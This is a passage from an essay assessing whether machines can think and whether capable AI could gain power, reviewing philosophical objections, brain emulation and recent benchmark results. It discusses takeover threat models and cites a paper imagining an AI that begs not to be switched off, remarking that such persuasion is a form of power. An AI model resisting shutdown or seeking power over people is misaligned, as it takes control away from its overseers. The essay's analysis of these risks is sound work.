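- Organisms, including bacteria, cope anyway. They continually rebuild their own bodies and die if they stop, so some things are good or bad *for them*, and this gives them goals that decide what is relevant.

The regress is real, but it affects living things too, because nothing can decide what matters by explicit procedures alone. A bacterium copes because evolution gave it receptors for some chemicals and not for others. Training similarly leaves a network responsive to some features and not to others, without any further procedure. Jaeger and colleagues object that people supply the frame for every algorithm, even when a network learns without labelled examples. Engineers do choose the data and the measure of success, but a bacterium didn't choose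 its frame either.

The difference they care about most is that an organism's goals are its own. This matters for whether anything can go well or badly for a machine, but it is much less clear why a goal that came from outside should make a system worse at detecting what helps to achieve it. A chess program's goal of checkmate came from its programmers, yet the program detects threats that grandmasters miss.

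Jaeger and colleagues also describe theirs as an incompleteness argument. They hold that algorithms can mimic relevance realization but can never capture all of it. The argument sets no limit on how good the mimicry can get, and the case for AI danger doesn't depend on the mimicry being perfect.

The researcher Sahil, whose views the essay *Questioning Computationalism* discusses, offers a related thought experiment. You are lying in bed, opening the window and moving the blankets to stay at a comfortable temperature. Without your knowledge, aliens copy you and your surroundings into a perfect simulation. Their computer will fail if it overheats, but the simulated you keeps adjusting simulated blankets, because its thoughts about temperature concern the simulated room and not the machine it depends on. Sahil expects language models to be similarly stuck in simulation and therefore not very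 determined to protect themselves. The essay's author replies that someone could simply tell the simulated person about the computer. Sahil accepts that this could work but expects it to be harder than the author does. People already do something similar when they treat high blood pressure, which they can't feel, because a doctor has shown them their reading.

### Minds as complex systems

Harris argued that intelligence is information processing in a physical system and that machines would therefore come to have it. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reply that computers will never match even the intelligence of a crow or a rabbit. They are materialists, but they object that every program is a piece of mathematics and that mathematics can describe only some physical systems.

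We can predict toasters, car radios and the solar system from the laws of physics. Landgrebe and Smith contrast these with complex systems such as living things, languages and stock markets, which they say have seven properties. New kinds of parts keep appearing, as when someone coins a word. The parts interact irregularly. Several forces act at once, as when a host offers a dieter a chocolate éclair. The system doesn't visit all its possible states in regular proportions. Energy flows through it, so it never reaches equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on its surroundings. And nobody can measure its starting conditions finely enough to predict where it will go.

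Landgrebe and Smith's newest paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), relies most on the fourth property, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as taking all the cases together. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after 20 rounds is about £265, but a player with ten wins and ten losses has about £35, so the overall average is a very poor predictor of a typical player's future.

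Machine learning, they argue, makes the same kind of mistake. A network trains on past examples, and the theory that explains why it should do well on new ones assumes that they come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing situations that the old examples don't cover, so a low error rate in training doesn't guarantee that the network will do well in the future.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two arguments for the other side. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, over a limited range of inputs. They point out that this doesn't show that training will find the right weights, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. The second argument is that a computer could simulate the brain's physics. They reply that this would require the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting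 particles, along with the surroundings they exchange energy with, and that nobody can measure those.

Both answers are fair, but they defeat only claims that success is guaranteed. To show that machine intelligence is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith also need the premise that a machine can't be intelligent unless someone has an adequate mathematical model of an intelligent system. Evolution produced intelligence without one, and engineers train networks to translate by adjusting their weights according to their mistakes, without writing equations for a translator's neurons. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machine translation works, and explain that it closely approximates "a subset of outputs from a complex system". That subset already includes translation, and nothing in their seven properties shows that it can't include planning or research.

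They also conflate predicting a system with building another of the same kind. They give the weather as an example of behaviour that equations can't capture, but forecasters use the equations of moving air to make useful forecasts several days ahead. No model can predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day next year, but a good one produces realistic weather for as long as it runs. Similarly, a machine could be as able as a person without predicting what any actual person will do next.

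Brains also have to learn from one past and then face a different future. Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is precisely what intelligence is. If so, at least one physical system does what they argue, on statistical grounds, learning from data can't guarantee. They predict that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training, which experiments can test. They concede that the flaws recently found in popular AI tests don't confirm this prediction, because a bad test can't show that an ability is missing.

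In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) answer all claims of impossibility by arguing that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That is a reason to be wary of such claims in general, but it doesn't show what is wrong with any particular one.

### The price of thinking in energy

Real thinking uses energy, and how much it uses depends on the material doing the thinking. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues from these two facts that thinking isn't independent of its material. Unlike an abstract program, an animal needs energy to think. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and an animal that used more energy on thinking than its thinking helped it obtain would starve. Thagard concludes that people shouldn't appeal to substrate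 independence to show that human-level AI is feasible or that minds could move into computers.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had defended a computational view of the mind for most of his career, came to a related doubt late in life. According to *Questioning Computationalism*, he compared a chip to a communist economy, in which every transistor gets power regardless of how useful it has been, and a brain to a capitalist one, in which neurons have to compete for energy. He suggested that this competition might be essential to intelligence. *Questioning Computationalism* describes the idea as baffling at first, because programmers have simulated competition in software for decades. But simulation can take a lot of extra computing power. A faithful emulator of an old games console, for example, needs a much more powerful computer than the console itself.

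If substrate independence means that the material makes no difference to anything, Thagard has refuted it. But substrate flexibility is enough for the danger argument, and whether energy use undermines that argument depends on how much more energy a machine would need than a brain. Suppose a machine that thought as well as a person needed a million times the brain's 20 watts. That is 20 megawatts, which a large data centre can supply, and at 10p a kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost £2,000 an hour. That is far too much to pay for one ordinary mind, but it would be well worth paying for one that could design a new drug in a week. If the factor were a trillion, the machine would use about as much power as all of humanity does now, and nobody would ever build it. A large enough energy requirement would therefore rule out such machines in practice, but an argument from energy has to establish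 how large the requirement is. Thagard argues only from the fact that thinking depends on energy, which doesn't establish this.

There is a physical minimum to the energy needed to erase information, and it is the same for living tissue as for any other material. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant and the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt device working at this limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

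Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, extends Landauer's limit from heat to other conserved quantities. In his framework, the lower limit for irreversible computation takes the same form whether a system stores information in the chemistry of a brain, the electric charge of a chip or the spin of a particle. He describes the framework as "substrate-neutral", so it does not support the view that only some materials can think. The framework is speculative, and Fagan also explores whether gravity could arise from the same limits.

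Fagan measures intelligence by how much goal-directed work a system gets out of each unit of information that it irreversibly processes. By this standard, if two machines achieve the same result, the one that processes less information is more intelligent. This is a reasonable way to define efficiency, but an inefficient machine could still take over a power station.

### A proof that learning to be human-like takes too long

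The cognitive scientist van Rooij and her co-authors accept that cognition may be computation and that a program for it may exist. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues 2024), they claim to prove that nobody could find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has everything a real engineer lacks. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes from a source called D. Each pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, and none contains errors. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, short enough to fit in her computer's memory, that meets this condition:

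$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. If 4 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 4% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but not too fast. With a margin of 1/*n*² and *n* = 100, a success rate of 4.01% is enough. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

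The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also give a fast solution to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, we get strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and we have to say which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this several times and keep the best result. If the best program clearly did better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, we could be confident that none does. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists assume that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly. If they are right, Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

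Without a fast method, small increases in complexity quickly make a problem infeasible to solve. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a thousand steps when n is 10, but when n is 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI made in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look impressive but will differ from people in exponentially many situations.

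In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap in the proof. In the story about Dr. Ingenia, D is the source of examples of human behaviour, but in the proof it is *any* source of examples that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have known in essence since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is a source that no fast method can learn from.

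Some sources are practically impossible to learn from examples. A good cipher may follow a short rule, but without the key its output looks like coin flips, however many examples one collects. Other sources are easy to learn. Suppose each situation consists of 20 random yes-or-no features, and the right behaviour depends on only one of them. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong features, so ten examples will nearly always be enough to find the right one, although there are over a million possible situations. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For instance, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

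Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of pictures, the mathematics stays the same. Yet networks learned to label those photographs accurately over a decade ago. By the same reasoning, learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones would also be intractable.

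A defender of the proof might say that human behaviour includes ciphers, because people can work through one with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If they leave out both the steps and a secret key, nobody can predict the result, but that has little to do with learning to think. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that no learning method has built-in tendencies that happen to suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, so the question remains open.

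Even a repaired proof would be about resembling people, not outdoing them. Chess programs beat people, and they often play moves that no human would consider.

### How common is multiple realization?

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that Putnam's octopus example relies on describing mental states and brains at different levels of detail. We describe hunger roughly, as anything that makes an animal look for food, but describe human and octopus brains in fine detail, so we find one mental state and two brain states. If we described both at the same level of detail, octopus hunger and human hunger might turn out to be different states, or the two brains might turn out to be alike in the way that matters. Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists identify the parts of the human brain partly by comparing it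 with the brains of monkeys and other animals. This comparison would be of little use if evolution kept finding unrelated ways to do the same thing.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro develop the doubt in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They say that two things multiply realize an ability only if their differences affect how they perform it. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't count, since both pull the cork in the same way. A corkscrew with two levers and one with a single lever may count. By this standard, multiple realization could be quite rare in nature.

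That would weaken Putnam's case against identifying mental states with brain states, but it does little harm to the claim that machines can think. If a computer did what a brain does by the same means, it would still think, though, like the aluminium corkscrew, it wouldn't count as multiple realization. If it did the same thing by different means, it would be a new case of multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro point out that such cases are rare in nature, but that wouldn't prevent engineers from making one. Critics of AI can also accept multiple realizability. Van Rooij and colleagues do, and they point out that brains, computers, water pipes and groups of people can all sort a list.

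### Which objections deny capability

*Questioning Computationalism* includes an imaginary dialogue in which a defender of machine thought asks a critic why anyone should care about "real understanding", and what a machine without it couldn't do. The critic suggests that it couldn't have an honest conversation in which it says what it really thinks. The lack of such conversations would be a serious loss, but it would hardly make a capable machine less dangerous.

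The defender's question is a good way to sort the objections, because the danger argument needs only a machine that can do things.

| Objection | What it denies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Understanding | Nothing that a machine does |
| Skill and the body | Human-like skill without a human-like body | Machines without such bodies that handle new cases as experts do |
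| Relevance | That algorithms can fully capture an ability all organisms have | Good judgement in situations that nobody defined in advance, unless this is only mimicry |
| Complexity | Intelligence of any kind in a computer | Reliable success on problems unlike those in training |
| Energy | That the choice of material makes no difference | Nothing, but the cost may turn out to be affordable |
| Intractability | That learning from data can produce human-like behaviour in a feasible time | Human-like behaviour in complicated situations under strict testing |

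Searle's objection concerns only understanding, and biological theories of consciousness, which tie experience to living bodies, also leave open what a machine can do. Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and her colleagues argue that machines' abilities are limited, and if they are right about a wide enough range of tasks, the danger argument fails at its first step. Jaeger and colleagues belong partly in each group, since they say both that algorithms can't deal with an open-ended world and that algorithms can imitate creatures that do. How much this limits a machine depends on where the imitation fails, and the only way to find out is to give machines problems nobody has prepared them for.

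## What the danger argument needs from the first premise, and the evidence

People have set machines a good many unfamiliar problems in the past two years. How much the results matter depends on how strongly one states the first premise, because "thinking does not need a brain" can mean at least three things:

- *The minimal claim*: something other than a brain can do some cognitive work.
- *The capability claim*: digital computers can do all the cognitive work that humans do, at a cost somebody could afford.
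- *The consciousness claim*: computers that did all this work would also have experiences.

A satnav is enough to establish the minimal claim, because it has no brain but still takes in traffic information, compares routes and picks one. Hardly any critic of AI denies this, but nobody expects a satnav to take over a country, so the danger argument needs a stronger claim.

The danger argument requires only as much of the capability claim as a machine would need to gain power. A machine that outdid everyone at research, strategy and persuasion would be no safer if it wrote bad poetry. So a critic has to find something machines can't do and show that they would need it to gain power. The argument doesn't depend on the consciousness claim. Much of the recent debate about minds and silicon concerns consciousness, though, and is easy to mistake for a debate about what machines will be able to do.

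### Seth on life and consciousness

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things are likely to be conscious. Unlike a digital computer, a brain has no division between program and hardware. Its neurons constantly rebuild themselves, and some of their firing seems to protect them from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Some neurons also signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places.

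Seth's positive case starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. He thinks conscious experience brings together signals from the body and the world to help the organism regulate itself and survive. He traces this regulation down to the single cell, which must keep renewing its own material. If he is right, a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily carbon-based. He adds that his case isn't conclusive and may be entirely wrong.

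Seth defines intelligence as what a system can do, and he says that his positive arguments apply to consciousness and not to the brain's cognitive functions in general. They are therefore not arguments against machine intelligence. The nitric oxide example does make it harder to build an exact silicon copy of a brain, but a machine can plan a journey without being such a copy.

Seth's theory could threaten the capability claim in one way, because he allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. He mentions three abilities that seem closely tied to consciousness in people and that AI has been bad at: generalising quickly to new situations, judging how much one knows, and learning from little data. If these abilities required feeling, and feeling required life, no ordinary computer could have them. Seth doesn't argue for this, and he thinks engineers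 could probably provide functions of this kind in ways different enough from biology to avoid creating consciousness. The suggestion is testable, since we can measure how well a machine generalises without knowing whether it feels anything.

### Aliens and computer chips

The philosophers Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel have recently argued, against views like Seth's, that consciousness can occur in very different materials. Their paper, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, treats substrate flexibility as a matter of degree. The more exactly we specify something, the fewer materials will do, so there are more ways to make a corkscrew than to make a plastic corkscrew of one particular shape. Likewise, far more materials might support "finding a good route" than "finding a route exactly as a human brain does", and the danger argument requires only the looser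 description.

Their argument is about aliens:

1. The universe contains, at some time in its history, at least a thousand species that pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate roughly as well as we do.
2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of different materials are conscious.
4. So consciousness is possible in substantially different materials.

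A thousand species is only one for every billion galaxies, while the median estimate in a survey of scientists was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. Pober and Schwitzgebel use chemistry to argue that life could be made of a variety of materials. Life in sulphuric acid, for example, might use carbon for its long molecules but add silicon where we use oxygen or nitrogen. The step to consciousness rests on a principle from astronomy, that we shouldn't assume we occupy a special position without evidence. If only creatures made of our materials were conscious, we would be suspiciously lucky.

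One can doubt all of this, since nobody has found any aliens. The important point for the danger argument is that Pober and Schwitzgebel assume the abilities at the start and ask whether there is also experience. They call a species "behaviorally sophisticated" if it can do the things in the first step, and they define the term so that it doesn't presuppose consciousness.

In a companion paper, *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) apply this to an alien who steps out of a spaceship and a robot fresh from the factory. Both greet you and are equally sophisticated. They argue that you should assume the alien is conscious but suspend judgement about the robot, because its makers designed it to imitate the signs of consciousness. That doubt would give someone playing chess against the two for money no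 reason to treat them differently.

Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that current chips can't be conscious until we have reason to think they can, because that is how we treat any other material. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't require the materials we are made of, we have no good reason to exclude silicon in particular. He says that to rule out AI consciousness because of its material, someone would have to show either that chips can't support sophisticated enough behaviour or that silicon has some other disadvantage. His openness about machine consciousness therefore depends partly on what chips can do. The capability claim doesn't depend on which of them is right.

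Some writers reject machine consciousness outright while granting machines remarkable skills. In the conference paper *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine an AI that perfectly mimics human emotion and begs people not to switch it off. They call substrate independence debatable metaphysics and conclude that switching the machine off would harm nobody. But a machine that begs well enough may persuade people to leave it on, which is a form of power.

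### Crows and parrots

Crows and parrots are a test of a narrower idea, that advanced thinking requires a brain built like a mammal's. Mammals do much of their reasoning and planning in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of cells. Birds have no such sheet, and the matching part of their forebrain is mostly clusters of cells. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago.

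In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight crows a box with food inside, too far from the opening for a beak to reach. The crows showed that they could get the food with a long stick. The experimenters then replaced the stick with pieces that were all too short, some hollow and others thin enough to fit inside them. Nobody showed the crows how the pieces went together. Four of the eight joined two pieces and used the longer tool to get the food. One crow, Mango, later made tools from three and even four pieces.

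A century earlier, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had made a chimpanzee called Sultan famous for fitting one bamboo stick into another to reach fruit. Luck wouldn't explain why a crow that has joined two pieces then takes the longer tool to the box and uses it. A crow might join the pieces by luck while playing with them, though, and half the crows never did it.

*Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference* (2020), by Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor, describes a different kind of test, given to keas, large parrots from New Zealand. An experimenter took a token from each of two jars, keeping both tokens hidden, and the birds chose a hand. They preferred the hand that had reached into the jar with the higher proportion of rewarding tokens, even when both jars held the same number of rewarding ones. Earlier studies had found this kind of judgement in apes and human infants.

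The layered sheet is therefore not essential. But birds are more like us than their anatomy suggests. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that parrots and songbirds have as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys, in far smaller heads. Stacho and colleagues (2020) reported that nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and owls cross at right angles, much as they do in a mammal's cortex. Birds may be doing roughly what we do with a different layout. And a crow, like Putnam's octopus, thinks with living neurons, so its intelligence doesn't show whether silicon would work.

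### A worm and a fly in a computer

Brain emulation would directly test whether thinking can run on silicon, but it has not got far. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Four decades later, no published model reproduces everything the worm does. One of the best, which Zhao and colleagues described in 2024, joins detailed models of 136 neurons to a simulated body. The simulated worm wriggles towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do.

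A map of connections shows which neurons touch, but not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons one at a time in living worms and watched how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. This supports the critics who say that a device copying only a neuron's electrical pulses would soon go wrong.

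Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging for emulation. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a working model with drastic simplifications. Every neuron followed the same rule, adding up its incoming signals, letting the total leak away over time, and firing when it passed a threshold. They set each connection's strength by counting synapses, and used the likely chemical messenger to decide whether the connection excited or inhibited the receiving neuron.

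When researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly stick out its mouthpart to feed. The model also predicted which neurons in between would matter, and experiments on live flies confirmed many of the predictions. The model had no hormones, no learning and no body, so the simplest description of the cells was enough for this behaviour. But feeding at the taste of sugar is close to a reflex, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

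So emulation has so far provided little direct evidence for the capability claim. Its slow progress isn't strong evidence against the claim either, because the AI systems that have improved fastest don't copy any brain.

### Mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can no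 longer separate good systems from better ones.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems. The correction explains very little of the rise. Even if half of the original answers had been wrong, counting only the sound problems would have raised the best system's score from 5% to about 10%.

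METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

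These figures have serious limits. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, and it described its June 2026 figures for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%. And a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an engineer for two days, because real work seldom comes with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

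### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the unfamiliar problems that critics have in mind. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a report from a technology news site, explains the scoring. ARC Prize gives each game to ten people who have never seen it and takes the second-best performance as the human baseline. A system's score on each level is the following, up to a maximum of 1:

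$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

If the person needed 10 actions and the machine needed 100, the machine scores 1%, not 10%. This penalises systems that succeed by trying everything.

At the launch, people had solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%. ARC Prize's revised paper in April put the best score at 0.50%. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test set-up, at a cost of $26,000.

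Astra could have received that score without failing more than a third of the games. A system would score about 63% if it completed every level but took 26% more actions than the human baseline, or if it matched the baseline on 63% of the levels, using the test's weighting, and failed the rest. The baseline is also high, because it comes from the second-best of ten people.

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model reached 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses designed for the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness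 that used OpenAI's own memory features. A low score may therefore show only that a system couldn't keep its earlier reasoning.

High scores can mislead too. In an early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's designers knew, and 0% on one they didn't. Opus 5's developers also knew what ARC-AGI-3 looked like before they finished the model, so they could have trained it on similar puzzles, although nobody has shown that they did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a researcher's private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

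Still, a rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months is strong evidence against the claim that computers can't generalise to new situations at all. If generalising requires feeling, as Seth's remark allows, then either these systems feel something or what they are doing isn't the kind of generalising that requires it. The Witness results don't show how far the ability extends beyond puzzle games.

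### Research that nobody could mark automatically

In all three tests, someone else has chosen the problem and a computer can check whether the AI has succeeded. Research is harder to test because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. To test it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. They then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, since the papers weren't public, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

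One question was about the personalities language models adopt. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for computing.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas were also good, and the reviewers said these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

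But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The detector agent thought of six approaches and discarded all of them within fourteen hours, after small experiments on artificial data. It had more than four days left, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left, but its paper had much the same faults.

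Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own methods. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have encouraged the weak negative result. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers researchers submit, and most people couldn't meet its standard either.

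The models have also changed since then. The main experiments used Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and came before the steepest part of that rise. But the rise doesn't show that a newer model would write a better paper, because research lacks the clear signal of success that a player gets on winning a game.

The agents' failings matter more to the danger argument than the rejections do. The agents gave up on good ideas after weak evidence, stuck with a bad plan despite repeated warnings, and misjudged how much time and money they had. A system that spent months trying to gain power while people tried to stop it would need to weigh evidence well, abandon bad plans, and keep track of its resources. If machines keep these weaknesses, they could surpass every mathematician and still lack the abilities the danger argument requires.

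### What would count against the capability claim

A single failure by a machine would prove little against the danger argument, because later machines may succeed, as Dreyfus found with chess. It also wouldn't be enough to show that computers don't understand Chinese in Searle's sense, or that no learning method can match human behaviour in every situation, because a machine could be formidable without doing either.

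A better test would be to repeat the experiment of Kirgis and colleagues on dozens of unpublished questions, in several fields, with each new generation of models. The agents should have good software, plenty of time and permission to report that they found nothing. If their engineering kept improving but experts kept finding the same bad judgement, that would be evidence that something important doesn't come with more computing power and training. The evidence would be stronger if human researchers with the same resources did clearly better. If scores rose on public tests but stayed flat on private ones, that would support the same conclusion, because it would suggest that developers were training models for the public tests.

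The claim could also fail because of cost. Suppose each halving of an agent's serious misjudgements made it ten times as expensive to run. Cutting such mistakes from half of its projects to one in sixteen would then raise its cost from $3,000 a week to about $3 million. Some governments and companies would pay that for an exceptional researcher, but they couldn't afford a million of them. Nobody has measured how the cost of running an agent rises as its judgement improves. We can't infer it from the $26,000 bill for a set of puzzle games, because the price of a given level of performance can fall quickly once engineers know how to reach it.

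## The case that intelligence gave humans control of the world

Even a machine that had excellent judgement and cost almost nothing to run would be dangerous only if intelligence brings control over the world. The main evidence that it does is the history of the human species.

### The comparison with other animals

People decide what happens to elephants, tigers and gorillas, any of which could easily kill an unarmed person. The argument from this fact to the power of intelligence has four steps:

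1. Humans have far more control over their surroundings, including over stronger animals, than any other species has.
2. Human bodies don't explain this, because they have no claws, armour or venom and not much strength.
3. The biggest difference between humans and other animals is mental. Humans plan, invent and explain things to one another far better.
4. So this mental difference is probably what gave humans control.

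This is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the case against the alternatives. Human bodies are more capable than the second step suggests. People throw much better than gorillas do, and because they sweat so well, a trained runner can chase some animals until they collapse from the heat. These abilities might explain how people hunted antelopes, but they hardly explain how people eradicated smallpox. Hands are harder to dismiss, since a dolphin as intelligent as Einstein still couldn't light a fire. But chimpanzees also have hands, though less nimble ones, and have never built a boat. Hands may well have been necessary without being the reason that humans, rather than chimpanzees, came to control the world.

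Yudkowsky imagines how our ancestors' prospects would have looked five million years ago. Predators had teeth and claws, their prey evolved shells, horns and poisons, and every new weapon led to a new defence, so no species ever won outright. An observer who saw our soft, weak-fingered ancestors would have ruled out their ever cutting stone with steel, because their bodies couldn't produce steel or get hot enough to melt metal. Changing DNA would have seemed even less plausible, because fingers are far too big to manipulate it. People managed both by making tools that made better tools. The story is a good warning against judging what a creature can achieve from what it can do with its body. It is a weaker guide to how much intelligence can achieve, because it includes only goals people reached and leaves out those they haven't, such as stopping ageing, which they have wanted for at least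 as long as they have wanted to fly.

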